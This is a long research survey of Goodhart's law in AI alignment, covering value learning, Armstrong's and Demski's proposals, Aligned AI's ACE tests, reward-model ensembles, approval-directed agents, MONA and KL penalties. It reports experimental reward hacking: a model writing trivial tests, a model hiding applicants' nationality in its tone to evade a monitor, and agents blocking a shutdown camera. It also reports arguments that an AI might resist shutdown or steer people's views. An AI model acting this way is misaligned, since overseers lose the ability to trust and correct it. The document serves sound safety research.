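Armstrong accepted that his approach needs realizability, but thought he could guarantee it. He planned to define V as the output of a fixed procedure that turns observations of people into a utility function, an idea he developed in his later research programme. V would then be on the list by definition, provided the list was large enough. This moves the risk into the procedure. If its assumptions about people are wrong, V won't match human values, even if the agent learns V correctly.

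He gave a partial answer to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. He argued that designers need only define something that would detect problems when they arose, rather than foresee every problem in advance.

He also argued that the one-half threshold applies only if V is roughly proportional to resources. If V falls steeply whenever something essential disappears, even a small weight can deter the agent from sacrificing it. He had worked out an example in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) with 1,005 features of the world, all starting at zero. The agent knows that people value five of them and that they value 100 of the other 1,000, but not which ones. It has 1,000 to spend, and spending x on a feature raises it to √x.

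| What the agent maximises | Each known feature | Each unknown feature |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 5 known features | 14.1 | 0 |
| Expected average of all 105 valued features | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| Expected minimum of all 105 valued features | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The agent that maximises the expected minimum neglects no feature, because it treats losing any valued feature as losing everything. Armstrong also made some features 40 times as hard to raise. Once there are about 40 of these, people almost certainly value at least one, so the agent raises them all, and every feature ends at roughly 0.6. This caution is right if V really is a minimum, but if V is closer to an average, the agent has given up most of what it could have achieved.

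The argument from steep losses also conflicts with Armstrong's condition that all candidates be on comparable scales. If V drops to −100 when something essential disappears, giving V a weight of 0.1 is enough to stop the agent from making a trade that gains the other candidates 0.9. But if the designers rescale every candidate to run from 0 to 1, the same loss lowers the average by at most 0.1, and the agent makes the trade. Armstrong conceded that every standard method of rescaling introduces some distortion.

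Demski agreed that extra assumptions were necessary but was reluctant to make them about resources. He mentioned that the candidates could instead be combined by multiplying them, each raised to the power of its weight. The product is zero if any candidate is zero, so the agent would never reduce one to zero. He expected this rule to have its own problems.

Armstrong returned to the dispute in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). He argued that any good reason for a more cautious rule, such as maximising the worst case, is also information about V, which designers can add to the average. Used alone, a worst-case rule can go badly wrong. If an agent has a trillion trillion candidates for things that people can't do without, and only one is real, the rule forbids it to risk any of them, whatever the benefit.

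Armstrong also conceded that Goodhart's law returns if designers leave out an important feature, though they can be somewhat wrong about how many features matter. For example, no function of world GDP and human survival will make an agent care about happiness. The problem also returns if they put a feature in the wrong category, such as by treating something essential as merely nice to have. A reader added that even a complete list may not be enough against an opponent. If an enemy has placed landmines to do the most damage, a driver who doesn't know the enemy's choices needs game theory, and the calculation looks much like the worst-case rule Armstrong had rejected.

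### When the uncertainty runs out

Yudkowsky had raised a different difficulty before Armstrong's posts. Any agent that learns about values needs a formal definition, T, of what it is trying to learn. As the agent gathers evidence, its current estimate U will get closer to T, but nothing brings T closer to V.

In his example, the designers define human values by some property of human brains. While the AI is young, it knows little about brains and is therefore cautious, and if someone shouts that killing the cat is bad, it takes this as evidence about T. Later it scans a brain in detail and finds that T, as the designers defined it, is highest when people receive heroin. It is no longer uncertain about T, so it learns nothing new from shouts of "stop". Its early uncertainty had kept it away from a region where T and V differ, and it loses that protection just as it becomes more capable.

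The designers could choose a target that the agent could never be certain about, whatever evidence it saw. But that evidence might not change its beliefs much either, in which case the agent would again ignore people who told it to stop.

Armstrong's version keeps some uncertainty permanently. In his exchange with Wei Dai, he distinguished ordinary uncertainty from "fuzziness", a vagueness in the concept of a good outcome that would remain even if the agent knew everything about the universe and human brains. This answers the worry that caution will fade. But Wei Dai objected that the agent might spend the universe's resources on values people could have but don't. It might also obstruct people who were trying to settle their own values, because once they had, they would want to change or replace it. He argued that if the only protection against this was the ability to shut the agent down,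 the design relied mostly on shutdown for its safety. Armstrong accepted the waste as a known loss, preferable to a likely disaster, especially if each extra unit of resources adds less to human welfare than the one before.

Yudkowsky doubted that uncertainty would make an agent accept shutdown. Suppose an AI considers three goals equally likely and believes that people know which is right. If it acts on a guess, it scores 1 when the guess is correct and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1/3. If it lets people shut it down and pursue the right goal themselves, the score is 0.6, so it prefers shutdown to guessing. But it can do better by watching people until it has identified the goal and then pursuing it, for a score of nearly 1. Since the AI can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

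Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Alexander, 2022) illustrates it with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. The AI has reason to ask people about colours, but no answer will make it doubt that it should make paperclips.

Defenders of the approach reply that the problem is the list of candidates, not learning. If V is on the list and the AI learns it correctly, the AI may be right that shutting it down would be a mistake. Yudkowsky agreed that a starting point from which an AI would reliably learn V would largely solve the problem. He wrote that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for such a starting point had failed almost immediately.

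## The value-learning programmes and their later course

Armstrong and Demski disagreed about Bayesian uncertainty, but they agreed that an agent unsure about V is safe only if V, or something very close to it, is among the candidates it considers. From 2018, several forum authors tried to work out where such candidates could come from, and they came to disagree about whether a single V exists.

### A utility function built from partial preferences

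Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9, published in 2019, was a plan to turn one person's preferences at one moment into a utility function. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out people's goals by observing them. The AI does most of the inferring, but its designers must supply the right assumptions.

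Armstrong's procedure for inferring preferences needs assumptions because behaviour alone does not reveal what someone wants. A man who loses at chess may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. Armstrong relied on an earlier proof that even a bias towards simple explanations cannot settle such questions. He therefore looked for preferences in people's mental models. A *partial preference* compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor, and has a weight that reflects how strongly the person feels about it. Nobody has more than a few of these in mind at once, so the procedure would also count the answers a person would give to hypothetical questions. The questions would be short because long questioning might create preferences instead of revealing them.

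The AI would then group similar partial preferences and extend each group into a ranking of all possible worlds by that group's narrow criterion. It would put these rankings on a common scale, multiply each by its weight and add them up. Preferences about preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, would raise or lower the weights. Armstrong expected most conflicts to end in compromise. In his example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online games. Preferences about extreme situations would count for less, because ordinary concepts may not apply there.

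The result of the ideal procedure would serve as V, and the AI's approximation of it as U. Armstrong argued that even a poor approximation should avoid disaster. Suppose an AI considered ending all close relationships because they sometimes cause pain. People can easily see that this conflicts with their other preferences, so a very intelligent AI should see it too. The argument assumes that the ideal procedure is right, and it covers only failures that people would recognise.

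One reader valued "positive conscious experiences" but had no idea how to extend that preference to every possible physical system, and did not see how standard machine learning could do it. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do this, and assigned the problem to the part of the agenda on how mental symbols refer to things in the world. He also had no firm answer to what would happen when people rejected the AI's account of what they really preferred. He suggested that designers who were confident in the result might want the AI to subtly steer people towards accepting it. Another reader questioned this suggestion.

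Armstrong put the chance that the whole route was possible at 10% or more, and the chance that some of its ideas would help other methods at 95%. In *Full toy model for preference learning* he applied the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences, which suggested to him that there might be a cleaner way to combine them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenged the assumption behind adding preferences together, arguing that utility functions do not allow for values that cannot be measured against each other.

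### When a concept splinters

By 2020 Armstrong was concentrating on a smaller problem, *model splintering*, which occurs when the concepts used to define a goal stop fitting the world. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the goal sensibly to the new situation. For example, the everyday idea of temperature has split into a quantity in physics and a feeling of warmth. A machine told to keep people at a pleasant temperature would need to identify which one they meant.

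This approach does not require a complete theory of human values, because the agent only has to get from one imperfect model of the world to the next. Armstrong argued that people's moral views develop this way. The approach also identifies when an agent should be careful or ask for help, whereas he thought it hard to tell how cautious a quantilizer is. A reader warned that no measure of uncertainty would catch every dangerous situation in advance. Armstrong replied that detecting a splintering was a matter of degree and only part of the process.

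In September 2022 Armstrong explained his hopes to the podcast host Filan, in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. In his example, designers train an AI on videos of happy people. The goal that best fits the data is to make more such videos, and an AI that pursued it might fill the universe with them. Armstrong believed that the next-best fit was the happiness of actual people, so designers who could rule out the first interpretation would be left with roughly what they wanted. He told Filan that he had not proved this, and that he saw the ease of extending human values as far more a question for experiments than for theory.

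### Aligned AI's two tests

Armstrong founded a company, Aligned AI, with Rebecca Gorman to run such experiments. It launched in February 2022 as a benefit corporation, according to the EA Forum's *Aligned AI* page. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, Armstrong said the company aimed to develop scalable solutions to the alignment problem and distribute them to the developers of powerful AI. One reader of his announcement, *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, objected that the company was relying on an idea whose merits people had disputed for years, and asked what had changed.

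The company's first public test was a set of pictures called HappyFaces, described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every other face has "SAD". A program trained on them could be learning to recognise expressions or to read the words. It then receives unlabelled pictures, in some of which the word and the expression conflict, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". It has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for text, so that a person can say which was intended.

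The test is harder when mixed pictures are rare. Aligned AI's method scored 92.5% when mixed pictures made up a tenth of the unlabelled set, though mostly random behaviour can score 75%. DivDis, an earlier academic method by Lee, Yao and Finn, tends to work best when about half the pictures are mixed. A reader pointed out that a program could sort the pictures into four clusters and then pair the clusters, so the test had more to do with clustering than with unfamiliar situations. The task also fixes the number of interpretations at two, which Armstrong acknowledged to Filan was a human judgment about which features matter.

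The second test used an agent that plays CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player avoids monsters and lava to reach a coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. Earlier researchers had found that an agent trained this way learns to run to the right and picks up the coin only if it is on the way.

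Aligned AI's agent, ACE, first explored 50 of the new levels without reward. It used the differences between the old and new levels to produce two candidate goals: reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A "prudent" version maximised the average of the two. For the full version, a person looked at one picture for each candidate and chose the correct one. The agent then practised on the new levels for 100,000 steps, rewarding itself according to the chosen goal. The table shows the results on 50,000 levels.

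| Agent | Goal | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | Keep moving right | 55.50% |
| Standard | Learned in training | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | Average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE | Candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues call this a more than fourfold improvement, because ACE beat the simple rule by 16.2 percentage points and the standard agent beat it by 3.6. In absolute terms, the success rate rose from 59% to 72%. The standard agent had no practice on the new levels, so some of ACE's gain may come from familiarity with them. But ACE was also pursuing a different goal, since it turned back for coins it had passed while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

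The prudent agent is the closest thing to a test of Armstrong's earlier proposal to average over candidates for V. It did better than an agent given a single wrong goal, and scored about six points lower than one given the right goal. However, both candidates were harmless, and an agent could often satisfy both in the same level. The experiment therefore doesn't test Demski's worry that a strong optimiser would seek out situations where one candidate's gains outweigh the true one's losses.

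Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that Aligned AI had raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million and had applied for a patent on ACE. Armstrong told Kahn that he wanted ACE to find the right goal the first time it encountered an unfamiliar case, without needing 50 examples. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check the result. The company was still posting on social media in November 2025, when it commented on OpenAI's finances (Aligned AI, 2025).

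### Several reward models instead of one

ACE keeps its candidate goals separate so that a person can choose between them. Researchers who train language models have more often combined the candidates in an *ensemble*. They train several reward models on the same human comparisons, each starting from different random settings, and treat disagreement as a warning. If four models give a reply a low score and a fifth gives it a very high one, the high score is probably wrong. To be cautious, they can use the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

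Thomas Coste and colleagues tested both rules in 2023. Since nobody can measure V directly, they used a large reward model as a substitute and trained ensembles of smaller ones on its labels. In some runs they made a quarter of those labels wrong. They were looking for *overoptimization*, where further gains on U come with losses on V. With best-of-n sampling, the two rules almost eliminated it and improved the final result by up to 70% compared with a single reward model. With reinforcement learning, the rules always reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

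The experiment followed a design by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who had used Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart failure to discuss their own results. Researchers in this area were therefore using the forums' vocabulary, although ensembles are a much older technique in machine learning.

Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found a limit to the method in the same year. Their reward models performed about equally well on familiar text but gave different scores to the output of a policy optimised against one of them. Ensembles helped, especially when the members had been trained separately from the start rather than only in the last stage. Some reward hacking remained because all the members made the same mistake. When the task was to give helpful answers, for example, they all scored lists too highly, so the policy produced more of them.

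This is a practical form of the requirement that V be among the candidates. Taking the lowest score protects against an error only if at least one model does not share it. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share any errors in those comparisons, and adding more such models will not reveal them.

### Learning with no final authority

Demski tried to avoid fixing a definition of V at any stage. His *recursive quantilizer*, sketched in 2018, applies quantilization to the agent's own development. An ordinary quantilizer ranks actions by a fixed U. Demski's version would also choose among possible successors to itself, including ones that judge outcomes differently, and would draw from the better ones instead of always taking the highest-ranked. A mistake in its present values would then have less influence on its future values. But the effect of quantilizing compounds over repeated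 rounds, so someone would still have to limit the number of rounds or correct the agent along the way.

His *Learning Normativity* agenda of 2020 set out what such corrections would require. Demski compared human values to the rules of a language, which people can learn even though every speaker sometimes breaks them and no speaker is the final judge of them. A suitable learner would treat any human feedback as possibly mistaken, could reinterpret old feedback in the light of new, and would not treat any measure of its own success as final. People could also object to how it reached a conclusion, even when the conclusion looked right.

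Demski offered recursive quantilizers as a first attempt to meet these requirements and revised the mathematics in December 2020, which brought the scheme closer to Paul Christiano's proposals for building up a trusted system in small steps. The work remained a mathematical sketch. The scheme removes the single formula that an optimiser could exploit, but does not explain what would make the successive corrections converge on anything people want.

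*The Pointers Problem* lists the difficulties of getting human values into a machine and describes them as so closely connected that they can look like one big problem. It treats them as important because it assumes Goodhart's law, and it calls for more work on approaches that do not model humans at all.

### Steiner's case against true values

In his series of posts *Reducing Goodhart*, Charlie Steiner questioned whether V exists in the form the other proposals assumed. People are physical systems, and inferring preferences from a physical system requires choosing a way to model it. One model might treat a person as a planner who makes random mistakes, and another as a bundle of habits. Both could fit everything known about the person's brain and behaviour but imply different preferences, and in Steiner's view neither has to be the true model.

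In the final post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner gave the name Absolute Goodhart to the usual view that human values are a tiny target and any miss is disastrous. In his alternative, Relative Goodhart, one can only compare sets of inferred values with each other. These sets mostly agree about ordinary life but disagree in strange situations. An optimiser that reached those situations would end up where the notion of human preferences no longer applies, which Steiner considered bad in itself. It would not find a wonderful outcome there that only the right model could recognise.

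He therefore judged proposals by whether they avoid pushing the world into such places, cover a wide range of human values, avoid obvious harm and let people say how they want to be modelled. Close human supervision does well unless people don't understand what the AI is doing, as happened when people training a simulated robot to pick up a ball rewarded it for placing its hand between the ball and the camera. Mild optimization keeps the world in familiar territory but does little to address how people want to be modelled. In an earlier post, Steiner accepted that quantilizers avoid bizarre high-scoring options, but thought a random choice from the top 1% was too weak for problems that people find hard.

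A reader objected that every option may be unfamiliar, because the future will differ from the past whatever an AI does, especially if people want it to invent new technology. Steiner agreed that his view was close to Armstrong's, since both held that human preferences are incomplete and that people can choose an acceptable way to complete them. He was less interested than Armstrong in building rough models of people with existing tools. His series ended with a list of unsolved problems, including how an AI could find the people in its model of the world and how it should turn their inferred values into plans.

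Steiner's argument allows many sets of values to be acceptable targets, but it doesn't make hard optimization safe. He reinterpreted the old proofs that U and V diverge as proofs that different inferred values diverge from one another, and an agent that maximised any one of them would still leave the region where they agree.

### Caring imperfectly for a brother

Alexander Turner thought the usual argument proved too much. In an August 2022 dialogue with an imagined Yudkowsky, he considered what would happen if his brother became a superintelligent dictator. His brother cares about him but presumably does not have a perfect copy of his values. If every imperfect copy of a person's values leads to ruin under strong optimization, his brother would create a future that was worthless to Turner. But Turner expected that future to be good for him. He concluded that either his brother's caring was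 perfect in some sense, his own expectation was wrong, or the argument was wrong.

Turner's imagined opponent replied that evolution had shaped people to care for their relatives. Turner answered that this explained where the mechanism came from but not why it worked. He also said that he would never consider an enormous number of plans for improving himself and choose the one with the highest rating, because he knew that this was likely to select a plan that only looked good.

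Several readers defended the original argument. One pointed out that Turner was predicting his own behaviour by introspection. If his idea of his brother's good were slightly wrong, his sense of whether things were going well would be wrong in the same way, so it would not warn him. Another thought that modern people care for each other well only because earlier generations could push back when others cared for them badly, which a dictator's brother could not do. A third suggested that the caring might be perfect in the relevant sense, because someone who wants whatever another person values, and who corrects mistakes as they learn more, does not need an accurate list of that person's values.

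The example is good evidence against the claim that any error in an agent's values must be fatal. It is weaker evidence about maximisers, because Turner's confidence depended partly on his refusal to search for the highest-rated plan. When he published the dialogue, he called its presentation somewhat confused but stood by the main point.

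## Judging each step instead of the outcome

Value-learning researchers looked for a description of good outcomes that an agent could safely pursue. In 2014 Paul Christiano suggested doing without one. His *approval-directed* agent, Arthur, has a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. An action's later results affect its rating only if Hugh would foresee them.

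The rating is still a proxy U, but Christiano expected errors in it to do less damage. An agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from its users, whereas if Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does half-hearted work and Hugh soon notices. Arthur would also keep its restraint when modifying itself, as long as Hugh disapproved of removing it.

In exchange, Arthur's decisions are limited by whichever is weaker, Arthur or its overseer, Hugh. In chess, for example, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano hoped to strengthen both together, in small steps.

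Hugh's ratings also have to reflect how much worse one action is than another. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh would instead give the detour 0.999 when the bridge is sound, because the delay hardly matters, the detour's expected rating rises to about 0.999, and Arthur takes it.

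One reader objected that an agent testing every possible action on a simulated Hugh would find one whose description brainwashed him into approving it. The reply was that Hugh should be smarter than whatever process proposes the actions, though a wide enough search would still find some that he misjudged. So Goodhart's Curse can still operate within a single step.

### The robot and the camera

Suppose a cleaning robot works in two steps. An overseer rates the first step by how useful it looks, and a camera scores the room after the second.

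| First step | Overseer's rating | Camera's later score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep the floor | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Turn the camera to the wall | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Apply an unfamiliar cleaning fluid | 3 | 9 | 12 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the sum of the rewards, so the robot learns to turn the camera. If the designers score each step separately, the reward of 12 never counts towards the first step, and the robot sweeps. This works as long as turning the camera looks less useful to the overseer than sweeping, even if the overseer hasn't worked out why a robot might turn it.

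Now suppose someone bolts the camera in place and the fluid really does clean better. A robot trained with ordinary reinforcement learning would discover the fluid. The robot that learns from separate scores would keep sweeping, because the overseer can't see what the fluid is good for.

### Short horizons and long plans

*Myopia*, in this literature, means counting only the reward from the current step or episode. A purely myopic robot would have no reason to turn the camera, but it would have no reason to sweep either, since the camera's score comes later. Approval fills this gap with the overseer's foresight. The three kinds of agent maximise different quantities:

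- ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards
- pure myopia: reward now
- myopia with approval: reward now + the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps later.

Training an agent on short-term rewards doesn't ensure that it thinks only about the short term. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and deducts 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it, unless it believes that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. In that case, if it presses, its predecessor presumably pressed too, and it ends with 1 − 10 = −9 points. If it refrains, it ends with 0. It therefore refrains, as an agent that cared about later episodes would. The post warns that a model might use similar reasoning to deceive its trainers.

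Richard Ngo made a broader case against myopic training in 2020. For any way of rating actions, he pointed out, there is an ordinary reward that makes the same behaviour optimal:

reward for an action = its rating − γ × the highest rating available at the next step,

where γ is the weight an agent gives to the next step relative to the current one. If predicting the ratings takes long-term planning, myopic training will favour agents that plan. Ngo also thought the method put a heavy burden on the overseer. Someone who trains an agent to write emails in the ordinary way can wait for the answer before rewarding it, whereas an overseer has to judge the email when the agent sends it.

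Rohin Shah replied that the effect of mistakes was what mattered. A small error in a reward for outcomes can give an agent reason to seize resources or resist shutdown. Small errors in rating single actions seldom do this, because the overseer would have to approve of those actions too. Ngo answered that an overseer who rates actions by their likely consequences is mentally computing a reward for outcomes. They ended up disagreeing about whether people can usefully rate actions in any other way.

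### Three tests at Google DeepMind

The main experimental test came later in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), with Shah as senior author. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, combines myopia with approval. It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward.

The method can also provably improve on imitation. Suppose the approval for an action equals the score an expert would collect if he took over afterwards. At each step, the agent then takes the action that would be best if the expert did the rest. An agent that does this in every situation scores at least as well as the expert, while a perfect imitator only equals him.

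The first two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. In the coding experiment, the model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second language model checked whether the test cases were correct, but it wasn't told to check whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA received the same rewards, but only the ordinary method let the reward for the program influence how the model wrote the test cases.

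The ordinarily trained model learned to write test cases that all had the same correct answer, and then a program that always returned that answer. Its measured reward rose, but it did badly on good test cases the researchers had held back. The MONA model had a lower measured reward and did better on the held-back cases.

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of the paper's lead authors, why the MONA model didn't write trivial test cases too, since these were correct and should have earned full marks. Lindner thought the checking model probably scored thorough test cases slightly higher, as a human overseer would. If so, the result depended partly on the checking model rewarding thoroughness that its instructions didn't require. MONA also didn't stop the model from sometimes writing a program that just listed the expected answers,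 because that takes only one step. A penalty on long programs discouraged this.

In the second test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

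The ordinarily trained model scored higher than was possible without using nationality, yet hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, it wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. Under MONA, changing the nationality did not change the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

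The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinarily trained model still hid it. The researchers suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality at all, and that this made the hidden signal easier to learn.

The third test came from a toy problem Armstrong published in 2015. An agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera is supposed to end the task after the first box, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push more into the hole. Agents with a long planning horizon learned to do this, and the MONA agent didn't. Approval with a lot of random error still worked if the agent could look a few steps ahead. However, the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already behaved as intended, which is much more than a real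 overseer would have.

### When the overseer looks at results

The protection disappears if approval depends on what actually happens. In a variation on the loan test, the researchers rated each summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and checking whether the copy made the right decision. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the copy responded to it.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore ranked ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether the action would help him finish the task himself. The next safest is to ask whether it would help the agent finish, which is less restrictive because people can often recognise a good plan they couldn't have made. A prediction market is riskier because traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score. The overseer would then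 approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. If the overseer waits for the real result and passes it back to each step, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

Ngo had described a similar failure, which Filan put to Lindner. An AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the finished book will contain propaganda for AI. An overseer who imagines the whole book to judge the first paragraph may be persuaded by the propaganda, or may foresee good sales without seeing the reason for them. Lindner agreed that such a policy could score well under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it, because the overseer would have to foresee the good result and miss the bad way the agent reached it. Filan thought this could easily happen if the agent delegated the work to a company or a program whose methods the overseer couldn't follow.

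### The cost in performance

MONA will almost always do worse than ordinary training on the reward that the designers measure. As an example of what it might miss, Farquhar and colleagues give "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would be unlikely to have approved it. Filan, who follows computer Go, replied that top players took the move seriously once they had seen it. He proposed training a Go program on a good amateur's approval to find out how far it could surpass the amateur.

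The three tests can't show how much performance MONA would lose in practice by passing up excellent strategies that look bad to the overseer, because none of the tasks was designed to include one. In the coding test the MONA model lost measured reward but wrote better programs, and in the loan test it gave up only the points that came from using nationality. Farquhar and colleagues thought developers could still detect and fix the failures of 2025 systems, so they recommended MONA for those systems only where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

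They also considered quantilization, but thought the cut-off and the base distribution would be hard to choose. Lindner told Filan that neither method was clearly better in theory and that he would like to see them compared in an experiment.

Follow-up work has been modest. Lindner wanted a demonstration on realistic agents, which had been too difficult when the project began. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returned to the box-pushing task instead. DeepMind's released data confirmed the original contrast for agents with neural networks. The ordinary agent blocked the camera 91.5% of the time, and the MONA agent never did. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with classifiers trained to recognise intended behaviour and hacking. The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. It had trained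 for 1,536 steps, while the original agents had trained for about a million. An agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn the exploit, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

### Does chat training already do this?

One forum commenter argued that developers apply myopia by accident, just as they apply quantilization by accident when they use a KL penalty. A training episode ends with a reward once a chat model has answered the user or a coding agent has finished its task. The user's next message starts a new episode, so training gives the model no reason to influence what the user does next. The commenter thought developers kept episodes short mainly because long ones make it hard to tell which action earned the reward, but admitted that the information might be out of date.

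The claim fits early RLHF well. *LMRL Gym* (2023) found that much of the recent work on reinforcement learning for language models, including the main RLHF papers, optimised a single response. It suggested that this was because researchers can evaluate one reply much more easily than a whole conversation with a person. The MONA team also regards ordinary RLHF as roughly myopic optimisation of human approval. There is also evidence that assigning credit is difficult. *FrameThinker* (2025), which trained a model to examine long videos over several turns, attributes the instability of such training in part to this difficulty.

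Other researchers treated the short horizon as a defect. *ArCHer* (2024) pointed out that a model trained on single turns tries to settle a request at once and doesn't learn to ask for information that would help later. It proposed training on the outcome of the whole conversation, such as whether a customer is satisfied. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) also rewards a model for how a conversation ends, and passes that reward back to every earlier turn. This restores the link that MONA cuts between later rewards and earlier steps.

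For agents, the effect of judging each step depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues end a step whenever the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could act on. A coding agent that runs a program, reads the error and tries again has therefore taken several steps, even if it sends the user only one message at the end. The commenter's version of myopia discourages the agent from planning beyond the current task, but it still allows multi-step reward hacking within the task. For example, the agent could weaken a test early on and benefit from it later. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this weakness in agents whose reward depends only on the final state, and lists MONA among the possible remedies.

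Rewarding each step does not by itself make training myopic. Lindner told Filan that "process supervision" often used to mean something close to MONA, but that in the training of reasoning models it now usually means scoring individual steps and still maximising the sum of the scores. In the cleaning robot example, maximising that sum leads the robot to turn the camera to the wall.

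## How a KL penalty differs from quantilization

The forum commenter who thought that developers apply quantilization by accident was referring to the KL penalty, which lowers a language model's reward as it drifts from the original model. The commenter called this "a more mathematically-elegant version of quantilization", but said developers had adopted it only because the output otherwise became incoherent. However, a quantilizer caps how many times more likely each action can become, while the penalty limits only an average across actions, which can stay low even if a very rare event becomes common.

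### A price on the average

Let P(a) be the probability of an action or text under the base policy and Q(a) its probability under the new one. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, of the new policy from the base policy is

KL = Σ Q(a) log(Q(a)/P(a)).

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the new policy's choices, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use it, and that people call it a distance although it doesn't meet the mathematical definition of one. One reason is that its value depends on which policy comes first. A quantilizer is a few nats from its base policy, but the base policy is infinitely far from the quantilizer, because the base policy sometimes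 takes actions that the quantilizer never takes.

Training with a KL penalty maximises

expected U − β × KL,

where β is the price of one nat in units of U. Suppose the base model gives reply A 90% of the time and reply B 10%, U is 0 for A and 1 for B, and β is 0.5. A policy that copies the base model scores 0.1. One that always gives B scores 1 − 0.5 × log 10, or about −0.15. The best policy gives B about 45% of the time and scores about 0.25.

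In general, the best policy multiplies each base probability by exp(U/β) and divides by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

Q*(a) = P(a) exp(U(a)/β) / Z.

In the example, exp(1/0.5) is about 7.39, so the weights are 0.9 for A and 0.739 for B. To see why no policy does better, solve the formula for U, which gives U(a) = β log(Q*(a)/P(a)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

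β log Z − β × (KL divergence of Q from Q*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when Q equals Q*.

The KL penalty favours familiar text, but it also rewards the new policy for spreading its choices, because it includes the logarithm of the policy's own probabilities. The kind of agent Carey rejected in *When to use quantilization* lacks this second term. It adds a bonus for the logarithm of an action's base probability to U and then takes the single best action, so it would always give reply A if β were 0.5 and always give reply B if β were 0.4.

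### Updating on the reward

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets Q* as the result of a Bayesian update. The base policy is the prior, and exp(U/β) measures how strongly the reward counts as evidence for each text. In the example, the evidence favours B by 7.39 to 1, so the odds on B move from 1:9 to 7.39:9. A lower β makes the evidence stronger, and at β = 0.1 the updated policy produces B 99.96% of the time.

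Without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or shares it among texts that tie for the highest score. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if U measured people's preferences perfectly, because moving probability from a lower-scoring text to the best one always raises the expected score. Researchers have seen milder forms in translation, summarisation and dialogue, where output became repetitive or less fluent. One model, rewarded for any text containing the word "Paris", ended up repeating the word as often as possible, although a single mention earned the full reward.

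On this view, training with a KL penalty is a form of *variational inference*, which means finding the closest match to a target distribution among the policies a network can represent. Choosing the target and approximating it are then separate problems, and either can go wrong. For instance, the target might assign zero probability to texts with curse words and keep the relative probabilities of all other texts. Developers could train a model to match this target, or discard any text with a curse word and sample again. A quantilizer's target has the same form, since it is the base policy conditioned on the action being in the top fraction q.

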